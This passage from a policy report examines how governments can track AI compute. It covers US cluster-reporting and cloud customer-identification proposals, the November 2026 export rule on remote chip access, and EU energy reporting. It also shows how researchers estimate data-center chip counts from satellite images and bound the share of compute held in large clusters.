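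The order had set the networking threshold at 100 gigabits per second and counted only machines in a single data center. BIS dropped the single-data-center condition, so a company could no longer avoid reporting by spreading one cluster over several data centers. But BIS also raised the networking threshold, which made it slightly easier for an owner to connect two large halls with slower links and report neither.

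Under the proposal, a company that was acquiring such a cluster, or planned to within six months, would have notified BIS by email each quarter. BIS would then have sent questions, which the company would have had 30 days to answer. A company with nothing new to report would have had to confirm this for seven consecutive quarters before it could stop. BIS would have learned about new clusters promptly, but it could have stopped hearing from an owner that built one cluster and kept running it for years.

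The proposal also did not guarantee that BIS would learn where clusters were or how large they were, although the order was meant to reveal both. BIS's questions had to cover topics that were mainly about AI models: how companies trained them, who held them, and how they performed in safety tests. The list of topics was open-ended, so BIS could also have asked for a cluster's location and chip count.

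The duty would have applied to companies organized under US law, including their foreign branches, and to people in the United States. An American company would have had to report a cluster that its branch ran in Norway. But if a separately incorporated Norwegian subsidiary held the cluster, the company could have argued that it had nothing to report.

In September 2024, BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds. Its January 2024 survey had gone only to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop powerful models. A company that only rented out chips might not have received the survey, so the answers could not be used to count all clusters. The answers are also confidential by law, so outside researchers can't use them to check their own estimates.

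The proposal was not final in November 2024, according to AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, and it lost its stated basis when Trump revoked the order. But the power to demand the information comes from the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president require companies to report information for assessing the country's industrial base. As long as Congress keeps that law in force, another administration could probably revive cluster reporting without new legislation.

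### Thresholds in chips

The proposal does not specify the numerical precision for its threshold of 10^20 operations per second. An H100 performs about 990 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second, so about 101,000 of them would reach the threshold. The chip is twice as fast at 8 bits, so 50,500 would be enough. The owner of 75,000 H100s could therefore have argued that they were above or below the threshold. The phrase "for AI training" doesn't settle which precision applies, because developers have trained models in both formats. Nvidia's Blackwell chips add to the ambiguity because they also have a 4-bit mode, which is twice as fast as their 8-bit mode.

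TPP avoids this problem because it accounts for bit length. The table converts the main thresholds using the National Law Review's per-chip figures (15,832 TPP for an H100 and 36,000 for a B200) and the H100 price of $28,200 from the earlier sales calculation.

| Threshold | H100s | B200s | Price of the H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 operations per second, 16-bit | 101,000 | 44,400 | $2.8 billion |
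| 10^20 operations per second, 8-bit | 50,500 | 22,200 | $1.4 billion |
| 26.9 million TPP (2025 rule, never enforced) | 1,700 | 750 | $48 million |
| 12 million TPP (November 2026 rule) | 758 | 334 | $21 million |
| 16 H100e (proposed treaty) | 16 | 7 | $0.5 million |

Five of Nvidia's 72-chip B200 racks together exceed the 12 million TPP threshold. In May 2025, BIS had advised exporters to look closely at data centers above 10 megawatts. At about 1,460 watts per chip, as in the CoreWeave example, 10 megawatts can power nearly 7,000 H100s, nine times as many as it takes to reach the new threshold.

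The last row comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superhuman AI. Its proposed international agreement would require monitoring of every cluster above 16 H100e. Two ordinary eight-chip servers would reach that limit, so the agreement would cover many universities and small companies. MIRI set the threshold this low to prevent secret training, including training spread over many small sites, whereas the 2024 proposal was meant to inform the US government about a few large companies.

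### Identifying cloud customers

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules for cloud providers began as a response to hacking. The Record's *Know-your-customer executive order facing stiff opposition from cloud industry* describes how Chinese and Russian hackers were renting American servers and attacking from domestic internet addresses. The National Security Agency is not allowed to monitor American networks. Trump signed an order on the subject in January 2021, on the last full day of his first term, and Executive Order 14110 added provisions on AI training in 2023.

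The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) proposed rules to carry out both orders. The rules covered "infrastructure as a service", which means renting out basic computing and storage on which customers run their own software. American providers and resellers would have had to verify the identity of every foreign customer. The proposal set no minimum rental size, so it would have covered someone renting one small server as well as someone renting thousands of AI chips.

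Providers would have kept most customers' names in their own files. Each provider would have sent the Commerce Department an annual certification that it had reviewed its customer-identification program, according to Clifford Chance (2024). Officials would have learned from this that the program existed, but not who the customers were.

AI training was the main exception. A provider would have had to report a foreign person's identity and training run if it knew that a transaction could allow that person to train a large AI model of a kind that might help with cyberattacks. Foreign resellers would have had to check their own customers and send similar reports to the American provider, which would have passed them on. The Commerce Department still had to decide which models the requirement covered.

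These reports could have revealed the Brazilian developer using Alder Compute's fictional cluster in Norway through an Irish reseller. Alder would have had to make sure the reseller verified the developer's identity. If the developer's model met the technical conditions, the US government would have received the developer's name. The cluster-reporting proposal would have revealed nothing, because 2,000 H100s are far below its threshold.

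The KYC proposal would have been much less useful for observing the leading developers, because it applied only to foreign customers. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute, but both are American companies, so the proposal would not have required their cloud providers to report their training runs.

Identity checks can also fail to show who is behind an account. Cloud companies told the Bureau of Industry and Security that they normally asked for an email address and a payment method before opening an account. Checking documents and ownership would clearly improve on that, but a customer can set up a shell company, and some commenters expected skilled hackers to get around the checks.

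As of March 2025, AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024) still listed the proposal as not enacted. Revoking the 2023 order removed the legal basis for the reports on AI training and the duties on foreign resellers, but it left in place the 2021 order, which still supported the basic duty to identify foreign customers.

### The November 2026 rule

Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) explains that, under the remote-access rule, a supplier now needs a license for advanced chips if it knows, or has reason to know, that they are going to a data center anywhere outside the US that gives certain companies access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP. These are companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

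The threshold measures how much compute these companies can use, regardless of the data center's size. BIS also says that an older rule already required a license if such a company had remote use of more than 50% of a data center's compute. The two tests catch different arrangements, as these examples show, assuming that a single Chinese company is renting and no other license requirement applies.

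| H100s in the data center | H100s rented to the Chinese company | TPP rented | Share of the data center | License needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 700 | 11.1 million | 0.7% | no |
| 100,000 | 5,000 | 79.2 million | 5% | yes, under the new test |
| 1,000 | 600 | 9.5 million | 60% | yes, under BIS's reading of the older rule |

An operator can't avoid the new test by dividing a customer's chips among several sites that work together. The rule adds up compute across "linked data centers", which share resources and workloads "as a unified whole" (quoted by WilmerHale), even if the link is only digital. But the rule appears to let a Chinese company rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators, for a total of 7,000 chips, without any operator exceeding the threshold.

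The rule also covers indirect access. Suppose a Singaporean company rents 1,000 H100s and uses them to train a model for a Chinese company. The Singaporean company is the only customer in the data center's records, but the supplier needs a license if it knows about the arrangement. This makes the check much harder, because the supplier has to understand what its customer is doing and for whom.

Suppliers have a strong reason to ask foreign data centers about their customers. BIS expects suppliers to obtain a data center's own customer checks, including checks on whether anyone in an embargoed country owns or controls its customers. If the data center can't or won't provide enough information, the law presumes that the supplier knows about a prohibited use, unless the supplier resolves the doubt before the sale. National Law Review points out that "knowledge" in export law includes awareness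 of a high probability, so a supplier can't protect itself by not asking.

A supplier's leverage is greatest when the data center wants to buy more chips. Once chips are abroad, whoever has them is responsible for complying. According to National Law Review, an operator that starts renting more than the permitted amount to Chinese companies may need a license even if the chips never move. Operators already doing this have until 17 February 2027 to obtain one, but those that want no more American chips have less reason to apply.

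This weakness should shrink as the stock of AI compute grows. If the stock keeps growing by a factor of 2.6 a year, about three-fifths of the world's AI compute in November 2027 will have been sold after the rule took effect. Suppliers will have had to consider these checks before each of those sales that went abroad.

Some of the rule's terms are still unclear. BIS says that data centers already providing "significant" compute need a license. WilmerHale notes that BIS doesn't define "significant," though it seems to be referring to the 12 million TPP threshold. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) adds that the rule doesn't explain what happens to a data center that applies for a license but hasn't received one within 90 days.

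### Information that reaches BIS

Most of the information from customer checks stays with suppliers and data centers. A supplier that finds no large Chinese customer makes the sale and keeps its records. BIS can ask for the records later, but until it does, it has no list of the data center's customers.

BIS learns more when a company applies for a license. It also receives reports under an exception for "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products and content without generating anything new. A supplier that uses this exception must tell BIS the Chinese company's name, how much compute it gets, and what checks the supplier made.

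Somewhat oddly, the rule gives BIS less complete information about small training clusters than about large recommendation systems. A Chinese company that rents 5,000 H100s abroad to recommend videos would be named in a report to BIS, while one that rents 700 to train a model might appear only in private records. BIS presumably requires these reports to make sure that nobody abuses the exception.

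BIS also receives information about shipments to particular countries. The new rule requires licenses for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, whoever uses them. This brings the number of countries with such requirements to about 45. Companies with American headquarters or parents don't need a license in the five new countries if their suppliers file monthly reports. These reports identify the parties and their ultimate parents, according to Legal 500, and include detailed product information, according to WilmerHale.

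The reports should give BIS a good record of which American-owned companies received chips in the five countries, but they don't show who rents the chips afterwards. If Alder had put its 2,000 H100s in Malaysia, BIS would have received a report about Alder, but the Brazilian developer could have been missing from it. In Norway, there would have been no such monthly report.

Most chip shipments to the United Arab Emirates need a license, which BIS presumes it will approve, but a group of approved companies don't need one. Even when approval is likely, the application can show regulators where chips are going. If an exemption doesn't require a report, regulators can lose that information entirely.

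Some chips may go to China under license. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) allows BIS to consider exports of H200-class chips if the applicant shows, among other things, that customer checks will prevent unauthorized remote access. These checks concern people who might reach the licensed chips over a network, so they give BIS no information about Chinese-made or smuggled chips.

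### The gap inside the United States

The November rule doesn't cover shipments within the United States, such as a chip sent from a warehouse in California to a data center in Virginia, because export law regulates exports, reexports and transfers within foreign countries. The new customer checks therefore don't apply to most of the world's AI compute.

The 2024 KYC proposal would have covered foreign customers of American providers, whether the chips they rented were in Virginia or abroad. It would have missed foreign providers such as Megaspeed, unless they were reselling an American cloud. The November rule can cover Megaspeed's data centers because they use American-controlled chips. Together, the two rules would let regulators see much more than either would alone, but neither would cover American customers who rent chips in the United States for their own use.

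Chris McGuire told ChinaTalk that the Commerce Department could close this gap under its existing powers. Others are less sure how far those powers go. WilmerHale points out that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it authority over cloud access, and that Congress never passed it. If a court decided that BIS needed such a law to regulate cloud access, the parts of the November rule that regulate renting could be struck down, while the controls on shipping chips remained.

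McGuire also wants the US government to know about any purchase of AI chips worth hundreds of millions of dollars, anywhere in the world. $200 million would buy about 7,000 H100s, far below the old cluster-reporting threshold. Requiring these purchases to be reported would show officials who bought the chips, and would still be useful if smugglers moved to a country that isn't on BIS's list.

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was one of two broader measures the government has considered. It set a worldwide license requirement for advanced chips, with exceptions for close allies and for orders up to 26.9 million TPP per recipient each year (Mondaq, *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking*, 2025). Some large data-center companies could have obtained a general authorization if they reported to BIS and limited where they put their chips. BIS announced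 in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and the November 2026 rule formally rescinded it.

The Commerce Department then drafted another rule that would have required US approval for AI chip exports to anywhere in the world. It withdrew the draft in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). An administration official described the discussions as preliminary. The US government has therefore come close to having a general record of chip exports at least once, but it has not kept to a plan for one.

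### Energy reports and laws on AI developers

The European Union's Energy Efficiency Directive requires data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to report their energy use and related data every year. That much power could run about 340 H100s, so the threshold is far lower than the United States' threshold for cluster reporting. A regulator can learn from these reports that a data center exists, roughly where it is, who runs it and how much electricity it uses.

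The energy reports don't show how many AI chips a data center has. A 20-megawatt site could hold about 14,000 H100s or only ordinary servers for banks and websites. The first round of reporting, in 2024, was also far from complete and missed some data centers. The reports would be more useful for observing AI compute if operators also had to list their chip models, which they already know.

Malaysia may go further. Its trade minister said in November 2026 that data centers there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). This would help the Malaysian government keep track of the chips that American officials worry about. It could compare the reports with its customs records and use the power figures as a rough check on whether the chips were still there. But a data center could report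 its imports correctly without disclosing who was using the chips.

Laws on frontier developers, the companies that build the most advanced models, provide another kind of information. California's 2025 frontier AI law imposes duties on developers whose models took more than 10^26 operations to train, and the EU AI Act's strictest duties apply above 10^25. These thresholds count the total operations in a training run, whereas the cluster threshold is measured in operations per second. A cluster at the 10^20 threshold would need about 29 days to perform 10^26 operations if it ran at 40% of its maximum speed.

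A regulator can use these laws to learn about companies and models, including models trained on rented chips. The laws don't create an inventory of chips, and they miss an owner whose cluster has never trained a model the laws cover. They can therefore supplement cluster reporting but not replace it.

### Are the rules worth the cost?

The cloud industry opposed the KYC rules from the start. In comments to BIS, companies warned that the rules would be costly and might drive foreign customers to foreign providers. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), a business lobby, argued that good cybersecurity practices would do more to prevent abuse than identifying customers, and supported letting providers run programs to deter abuse instead. BIS had already proposed to exempt providers with good enough programs if they applied.

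The Chamber's argument is quite strong in the case of hackers who rent cheap servers. They can change accounts quickly, and a provider may be able to stop them by noticing suspicious traffic, without learning their names. Checking the documents of every small foreign customer would be expensive, and the most dangerous customers would be the most likely to have convincing forgeries.

The case against customer-identification rules is weaker for AI compute. A customer who rents 758 H100s for a year at $2 an hour each pays more than $13 million, and a provider would normally want to know the identity of a customer that large. Good security practices might stop an attack, but they don't show regulators who is renting thousands of chips. A know-your-customer (KYC) rule with a compute threshold would avoid most of the cost of the 2024 proposal and keep most of what it could reveal about AI.

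The concern about foreign competitors is also weaker for AI than for ordinary cloud services. A customer who leaves an American provider for one in Singapore will often still use American-controlled chips, which the November rule covers. But if Chinese chips become good enough for more foreign data centers, strict customer checks on American chips could push some customers beyond the reach of US law.

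The expected burden of cluster reporting was small. BIS estimated that it would take companies 5,000 hours a year in total, or about 333 hours each if 15 companies had to report. That is about eight weeks of one employee's time. The November rule is considerably more demanding. Holland & Knight describes a significant new burden on businesses from chip designers to cloud providers, largely because they have to investigate customers they don't deal with directly.

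Regulators would benefit from formal reports even though researchers can already estimate who owns most of the world's AI compute. Public estimates can be badly wrong about a single company, as Epoch AI's first total for Amazon's Trainium2 chips was. A duty to report would have given regulators the right number whether or not Amazon chose to publish it, and reports could also cover smaller owners that researchers can't identify.

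Collecting this information creates a security risk, because a full list of large clusters would be valuable to spies and saboteurs. BIS acknowledged that the reports would be extremely sensitive. The risk is a good reason to limit who can read the list and how much detail it contains, but a weaker reason not to have one, since the locations of many of the largest sites are already public.

### The channels compared

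The US export rules are in force, but the US proposals designed specifically to require cluster reporting and cloud-customer identification were not final when AGORA last recorded them.

| Channel | Threshold | Status | What a regulator can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| US cluster reporting (2023 order, 2024 proposal) | 10^20 operations per second | order revoked January 2025; proposal not final in November 2024 | existence and owner of a cluster; location and size if BIS asks |
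| US cloud KYC (2024 proposal) | none for identity; AI reports depend on the model | not final in March 2025 | foreign customers' names, mostly in providers' records; some foreign training runs |
| US remote-access rule, customer checks | 12 million TPP for companies from embargoed countries | in force since 19 November 2026 | customers and their owners, mostly in company records; more in license applications |
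| US remote-access rule, recommender exception | applies to exempt use above 12 million TPP | in force since 19 November 2026 | the user's name and amount of compute, reported to BIS |
| US licenses and monthly reports for five countries | no aggregate threshold | in force since 19 November 2026 | recipients and shipments, but usually not later renters |
| EU energy reporting | 500 kilowatts | in force, with incomplete reporting | sites, operators and energy use, but not AI chips |
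| Malaysian data-center disclosure | not announced | announced November 2026 | GPU imports and power use |
| Laws on frontier developers | 10^25 or 10^26 training operations | in force in the EU and California | developers and models, but not an inventory of chips |
| MIRI's proposed agreement | 16 H100e | proposal only | nearly every cluster, if governments joined and complied |

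## How much compute sits in clusters above a reporting threshold

Estimates of ownership show how much compute a company has, but not how it has grouped its chips. Google's 5 million H100e could be in a dozen large campuses or in hundreds of small halls, and a cluster-reporting rule would treat these very differently. A fairly small owner can also have one large cluster. Tesla's disclosed training capacity is well under 1% of the world's stock, but Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), an investment firm's count of AI chips, puts its Cortex cluster at roughly 66,000 H100e.

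To estimate how much compute a threshold would cover, researchers have to find individual sites and add up their compute. One of the two main public datasets for this is based mostly on owners' announcements, and the other on what researchers can see from outside.

### A dataset built from announcements

Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, collected public data on about 500 systems from 2019 to early 2025. They found systems through automated Google searches and existing lists of supercomputers, then searched by hand for each system's chips, owner, location and start date. Company announcements were among their best sources. They also used Epoch AI's records of notable AI models and the Top500, a ranking of supercomputers that relies on voluntary submissions.

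A system qualified if it used AI chips, stood on one contiguous campus, and had at least 1% of the performance of the world's leading system when it began operating. In March 2025, the leading system was xAI's Colossus, with 200,000 H100s and H200s, so the cutoff was about 2,000 H100e. By the end of November 2026, the largest site was Colossus 2, with 1.475 million H100e according to Epoch AI. The same 1% rule would now exclude a new cluster of 14,000 H100e, which is 18 times the size of the smallest cluster that could matter under the US remote-access rule.

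Pilz and colleagues estimated from chip production and sales that their dataset covered 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. They found a much larger share of famous systems, about half of those used in the 25 largest training runs they knew of. Large and well-publicized clusters were evidently more likely to be included, so the dataset probably overstates how much of the world's compute is in large clusters.

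Owners also differ in how much they disclose. The dataset includes few TPUs because Google used them internally and published little about where it installed them. This is a serious gap, since TPUs made up most of Google's compute. Chinese systems were also hard to cover, so Pilz and colleagues used a separate search method for them and discussed the results among their main limitations. They thought Chinese owners might have become more secretive, but that this had not affected the dataset's coverage. That is difficult to check because a search of public sources can't count unannounced systems.

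Epoch AI took over the dataset and, according to its *AI data centers*, last updated it in March 2026. The stock is growing so quickly that the dataset is too old for a current estimate.

### Measuring a data center from outside

Epoch's second dataset, its data-center hub, relies less on owners' announcements. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that researchers first find sites through news reports, company statements, social media and satellite images. Some discoveries are accidental, as when researchers looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data center came across new Amazon and Microsoft sites in the same business park.

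An AI data center looks a lot like a warehouse from above, except that it has rows of cooling units with fans, a line of backup generators, and an electrical substation nearby. Diesel generators pollute the air, so their owners usually need a local air-quality permit, which lists the number of generators and the capacity of each. Owners often install enough backup power for the whole site, but this is becoming less common at the largest AI data centers.

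The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* argues that permits and company publications aren't enough on their own and that satellite images provide an independent check. But the study draws on Epoch's project, so it doesn't independently test Epoch's results.

The cooling units matter most, because servers turn almost all their electricity into heat. Epoch AI collected specifications for hundreds of cooling products and used them to build a model that predicts a unit's capacity from its type, size, and number of fans. One Google building in Omaha has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and the model estimated that they could remove 210.5 megawatts of heat. A permit listed a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, which converts to 211.7 megawatts.

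The next step is to estimate IT power, the electricity available to the computing equipment:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

The overhead accounts for heat from power supplies and lighting. Multiplying IT power by another factor, usually 1.2 for hyperscalers and 1.4 for others, gives the power of the whole facility, including cooling.

Few estimates will be as close as the one for Omaha. Product specifications suggest that true cooling capacity could be half or double what the model predicts. Where Epoch AI had another figure to compare, the model's predictions were between 77% and 118% of it, though Epoch had tuned the model partly on those cases. Epoch AI expects about 80% of the IT power estimates in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

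Some errors are much larger. Epoch AI once mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, an unrealistic figure for a building of that size. The model doesn't work on Amazon's standard data centers because they have no obvious outdoor cooling fans, even though one can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips. Researchers can also disagree about well-known sites. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* notes that Epoch ranks Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, as the first to reach a gigawatt, while SemiAnalysis ranks it fourth.

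### From megawatts to H100e

Lake Mariner, a site used by Anthropic, is a convenient example because it has only one type of chip. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* lists it as having 210 megawatts of IT power and using Google's TPUv7 chips.

Part of that power goes to ordinary processors, memory, networking and other equipment. For servers not made by Nvidia, Epoch AI assumes that the total is 1.74 times what the AI chips use. The chips at Lake Mariner would therefore get:

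210 MW / 1.74 = 120.7 MW

Epoch's chip count implies about 960 watts per TPUv7, so the number of chips is:

120.7 MW / 960 W = about 125,700

Each one counts as about 2.33 H100e, which gives a total of 293,000 H100e, or about 1,400 per megawatt.

The result depends heavily on which chips a site has. Huawei's data center in Horinger, in northern China, gets about 480 H100e from each megawatt, so 210 megawatts there would provide only about 100,000 H100e. Epoch AI usually doesn't know which chips a site has, so it infers them from what the owner was buying about three months before the site opened.

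In November 2026, Epoch AI cut its estimate for another Huawei site, in Wuhu, from 97,000 to 53,000 H100e, although its estimate of the site's power barely changed. Epoch had assumed that all the chips were Huawei's Ascend 910C, but it now thinks there are several types, including more than 80,000 Nvidia H20s.

### Horinger and the limits of outside measurement

Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, applied these methods to the Horinger site. The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-story buildings. Cottier and Bye left out the buildings in the North zone, which have so few cooling towers that they are unlikely to hold powerful AI chips. They estimated that the four densely cooled buildings in the West and South zones could support 286 megawatts of IT power.

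Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) also cites signs that the buildings were running. One satellite image showed what appeared to be water vapor above a cooling tower. In another, the fans had colored "ghosts", which appear when something moves while the satellite is taking the picture. Cars were parked in front of one building. By August 2026, three of the four buildings seemed to be operating, and Epoch expected the fourth to start in December.

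A building may hold fewer servers than its cooling can support, so Epoch AI multiplied its capacity estimates by 76%, the reported share of server racks in use in the Horinger area. That gives 170 megawatts for the three operating buildings.

Cottier and Bye then used Huawei's estimated chip sales, with a four-month delay, to estimate which chips the buildings contained. They got about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, or 81,000 H100e in total. The 910Cs would be around 11% of all those sold by the end of March 2026, which is plausible for one of Huawei's main sites. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, a news report on the study, gives the capacity of the substation as 304 megawatts and that of the backup generators as 230 megawatts. The power estimate based on cooling, 286 megawatts, falls between the two.

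None of these checks reveals what is inside the buildings. The 90% interval for Horinger's compute is 36,000 to 141,000 H100e. If the 2024 US proposal, with its threshold of 50,500 H100s at 8-bit precision, had applied in China, an official with only this study would think Horinger was probably above the threshold but couldn't be confident. A site visit or an honest report from Huawei would settle whether it was.

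Outsiders know even less about who uses the chips. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) covers a larger site, also in Inner Mongolia, with an estimated 123,000 H100 equivalents. It describes the chips as "possibly" owned and used by ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. Until late October, Epoch AI listed VNET, the company the campus is named after, as the owner.

Cottier and Bye searched China's major data-center hubs and thought only the VNET site and Wuhu were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Epoch's revised figure puts Wuhu below Horinger. Those three sites and Envision Galaxy Ulanqab, which opened in November, total about 305,000 H100e. If China had a tenth of the world's stock in mid-2026, it had roughly 3.3 million H100e, and these four sites would account for less than a tenth of that. Either China's chips are spread over many smaller sites, or researchers have missed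 some large ones.

### A lower bound for each threshold

There doesn't appear to be a published estimate of how the world's AI compute is distributed by cluster size. But Epoch's figures for individual sites can provide a lower bound on the compute in clusters above a threshold, if each site counts as one cluster.

The thresholds used here are 100,000, 50,000, 10,000 and 1,000 H100e. The first two are close to the two readings of the 2024 US proposal, and the last is a little above the 758 H100s in the remote-access rule of November 2026. The table lists 15 sites with recent compute estimates. The estimates come from Epoch AI, except the one for the small Atlanta site, which comes from Globaia, a website that republishes Epoch's data.

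| Site | H100e | IT power |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 1,475,000 | 1,246 MW |
| Stargate Abilene | 1,019,000 | 824 MW |
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 818,000 | 1,037 MW |
| Meta Prometheus | 770,000 | 676 MW |
| Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | 769,000 | 636 MW |
| Google Pryor (North) | 637,000 | |
| Anthropic Lake Mariner | 293,000 | 210 MW |
| Colossus 1 | 280,000 | |
| Meta Aiken | 147,000 | 129 MW |
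| Meta Los Lunas | 134,000 | 118 MW |
| VNET Bayin Ulanqab | 123,000 | 221 MW |
| Huawei Horinger | 81,000 | 170 MW |
| Huawei Wuhu | 53,000 | 197 MW |
| Envision Galaxy Ulanqab | 48,000 | 118 MW |
| xAI QTS Atlanta | 11,000 | 17 MW |

Eleven of these sites are above 100,000 H100e, and together they have about 6.5 million. At the end of November 2026, Epoch AI covered 99 sites with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of IT power. The 13 sites in the table that have power figures average about 1,025 H100e per megawatt. At that ratio, all 99 sites would have about 16 million H100e.

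Epoch AI estimates that the hub included 45% of the world's operating AI compute on 6 November. If the hub's 16 million H100e is 45%, the world had about 36 million H100e in operation, which is roughly what the sales data imply with a one-quarter delay for installation.

The number of sites limits how much compute can be below each threshold. Even if the other 88 sites each had just under 100,000 H100e, they would have less than 8.8 million between them. At least 7.2 million of the 16 million, or 45%, must therefore be in sites above 100,000. In general, if the hub's total is T and n of its sites are not known to exceed a threshold t, then:

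share above the threshold ≥ (T − n × t) / T

| Threshold | Sites known to exceed it | Other sites (n) | Minimum share of the hub's compute | Minimum share of world compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100e | 11 | 88 | 45% | 20% |
| 50,000 H100e | 13 | 86 | 73% | 33% |
| 10,000 H100e | 15 | 84 | 95% | 43% |
| 1,000 H100e | 15 | 84 | over 99% | 45% |

The last column multiplies the hub's share by 45% and assumes that none of the compute outside the hub is above the threshold.

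The total of 16 million could be too high, because many of the sites in the table are new and have efficient chips. A lower total weakens the bound from the formula, but it also makes the 11 known sites a larger part of the hub. With a total of 12 million, they would account for 54%. If we use the higher of the two bounds for each total, the share of the hub's compute in sites above 100,000 H100e is at least about 42%, whatever the total is. The minimum is about 60% for the 50,000 threshold and 89% for the 10,000 threshold. These minimums depend on the estimates for the listed sites being right. If the estimate for Los Lunas or the VNET site were too high by a factor of 1.4, that site would actually be below 100,000.

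The true shares are probably well above these bounds. The 84 sites missing from the table would average about 110,000 H100e each, so many of them must be above 100,000. One is DayOne Nusajaya in Malaysia, which has 473 megawatts according to Epoch AI and would exceed 100,000 H100e even with Wuhu's inefficient mix of chips. If we guess that two-thirds of the compute at these 84 sites is in sites above 100,000, the share for the whole hub is nearly 80%.

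That 80% is not a reliable estimate for the whole world, because Epoch AI looks mainly for sites that opened in 2024 or later and will have at least about 100 megawatts when complete, with a lower threshold outside the United States. The compute it hasn't found is therefore probably in smaller or older sites. If none of that compute were in sites above 100,000 H100e, such sites would have about 36% of the world's compute. The real figure is presumably higher, because the hub probably also misses some large campuses.

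The coverage estimate has a 90% interval of 30% to 78%. At the low end, at least 28% of world compute is in clusters above 10,000 H100e; at the high end, at least 74% is.

There is even less public data about clusters near 1,000 H100e, the range that includes the remote-access rule's threshold. Air Street Press counts 460,904 deployed Hopper GPUs, about 88% of them in six entries that each have at least 23,536. But its total is only about a ninth of the 4 million Hoppers that Nvidia said it had shipped outside China, and the tracker is much more likely to include a famous cluster than an ordinary one. A thousand H100s need only about 1.5 megawatts, so they could fit in part of an ordinary data center and would be nearly impossible to pick out in a satellite image.

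A fixed threshold also covers more sites over time. In August 2024, the largest site known to Epoch AI was a Google data center with 80,000 H100e, so no known site reached 100,000. The record size has since doubled every seven months. When BIS published its proposal in September 2024, the higher reading of its threshold would have covered at most one or two sites in the world.

### What counts as one cluster

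The calculation above treats every data center as a single cluster, which isn't always right. Epoch AI counts buildings as one data center if they have the same hardware owner or facility operator and are close together, usually less than 10 kilometers apart, even if they aren't networked. Pilz and colleagues required a contiguous campus. The 2024 US proposal instead depended on whether fast links connected the machines, wherever they were.

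The Horinger estimates show how much the definition can matter. Epoch AI puts 19,000 H100e in the one operating building in the West zone, and about 22,000 and 40,000 in the two in the South zone. With a threshold of 50,000 H100e, the amount of compute that Huawei would have to report depends on how the rule groups these buildings:

| What counts as a cluster | Largest cluster | Compute above the threshold |
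|---|---|---|
| Each building | 40,000 H100e | none |
| Each zone | 62,000 H100e | 62,000 H100e |
| The whole campus | 81,000 H100e | 81,000 H100e |
| Each tenant's part, with ten equal tenants | 8,100 H100e | none |

Only the last row is hypothetical. Satellite images can't show whether cables connect the zones, so outsiders don't know which of the first three rows would apply under a rule based on networking.

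Whether buildings are counted together or separately matters less for the largest campuses. Epoch AI estimates that each building at Stargate Abilene uses 147 megawatts in total, which leaves roughly 105 to 122 megawatts for computing. The site's 824 megawatts would then be spread over seven or eight buildings, each with at least 127,000 H100e and so above the 100,000 threshold on its own.

Even a site's developer may not have decided how to connect its chips. In Ellendale, North Dakota, Applied Digital planned two buildings of 100 and 150 megawatts for CoreWeave, with an estimated 110,000 Blackwell chips. Epoch AI notes that Applied Digital's chief executive said the chips could all be connected, but that it wasn't clear whether they would be. Its table still lists the site as a single cluster. If the chips were divided in proportion to power, the smaller building would have 44,000, just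 below the roughly 44,400 B200s that would trigger reporting under the 2024 proposal at 16-bit precision. The owner might therefore avoid reporting that building by not connecting it to the other one.

Pilz and colleagues expect that companies may increasingly spread a training run across several locations, because it is hard to get enough power at one. The 2024 proposal would count twenty sites with 5,000 H100e each as one cluster of 100,000 H100e if the links between them were fast enough. A campus-based definition would count each site separately, so none would reach 10,000.

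But a rule based on links can also include too much. Cloud companies need fast connections between their data centers for ordinary business, so a literal reading of the proposal might count a hyperscaler's whole fleet, such as Google's, as one cluster. The regulator would then learn little that it didn't already know. A better test would be whether the links are fast enough for the sites to train a model together, but the speed needed depends on the training method, and the test would be harder to write into law.

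Epoch AI notes that one data center can run many jobs at once or be divided among several users. Suppose twenty developers each rent 5,000 H100e of a 100,000 H100e cluster, and the reporting threshold is between those two sizes. A reporting duty on owners would cover the whole cluster, while a duty on users would cover none of it. The reverse is also possible, since a developer could rent 5,000 H100e from each of twenty owners and have access to 100,000 without any owner having a cluster above the threshold.

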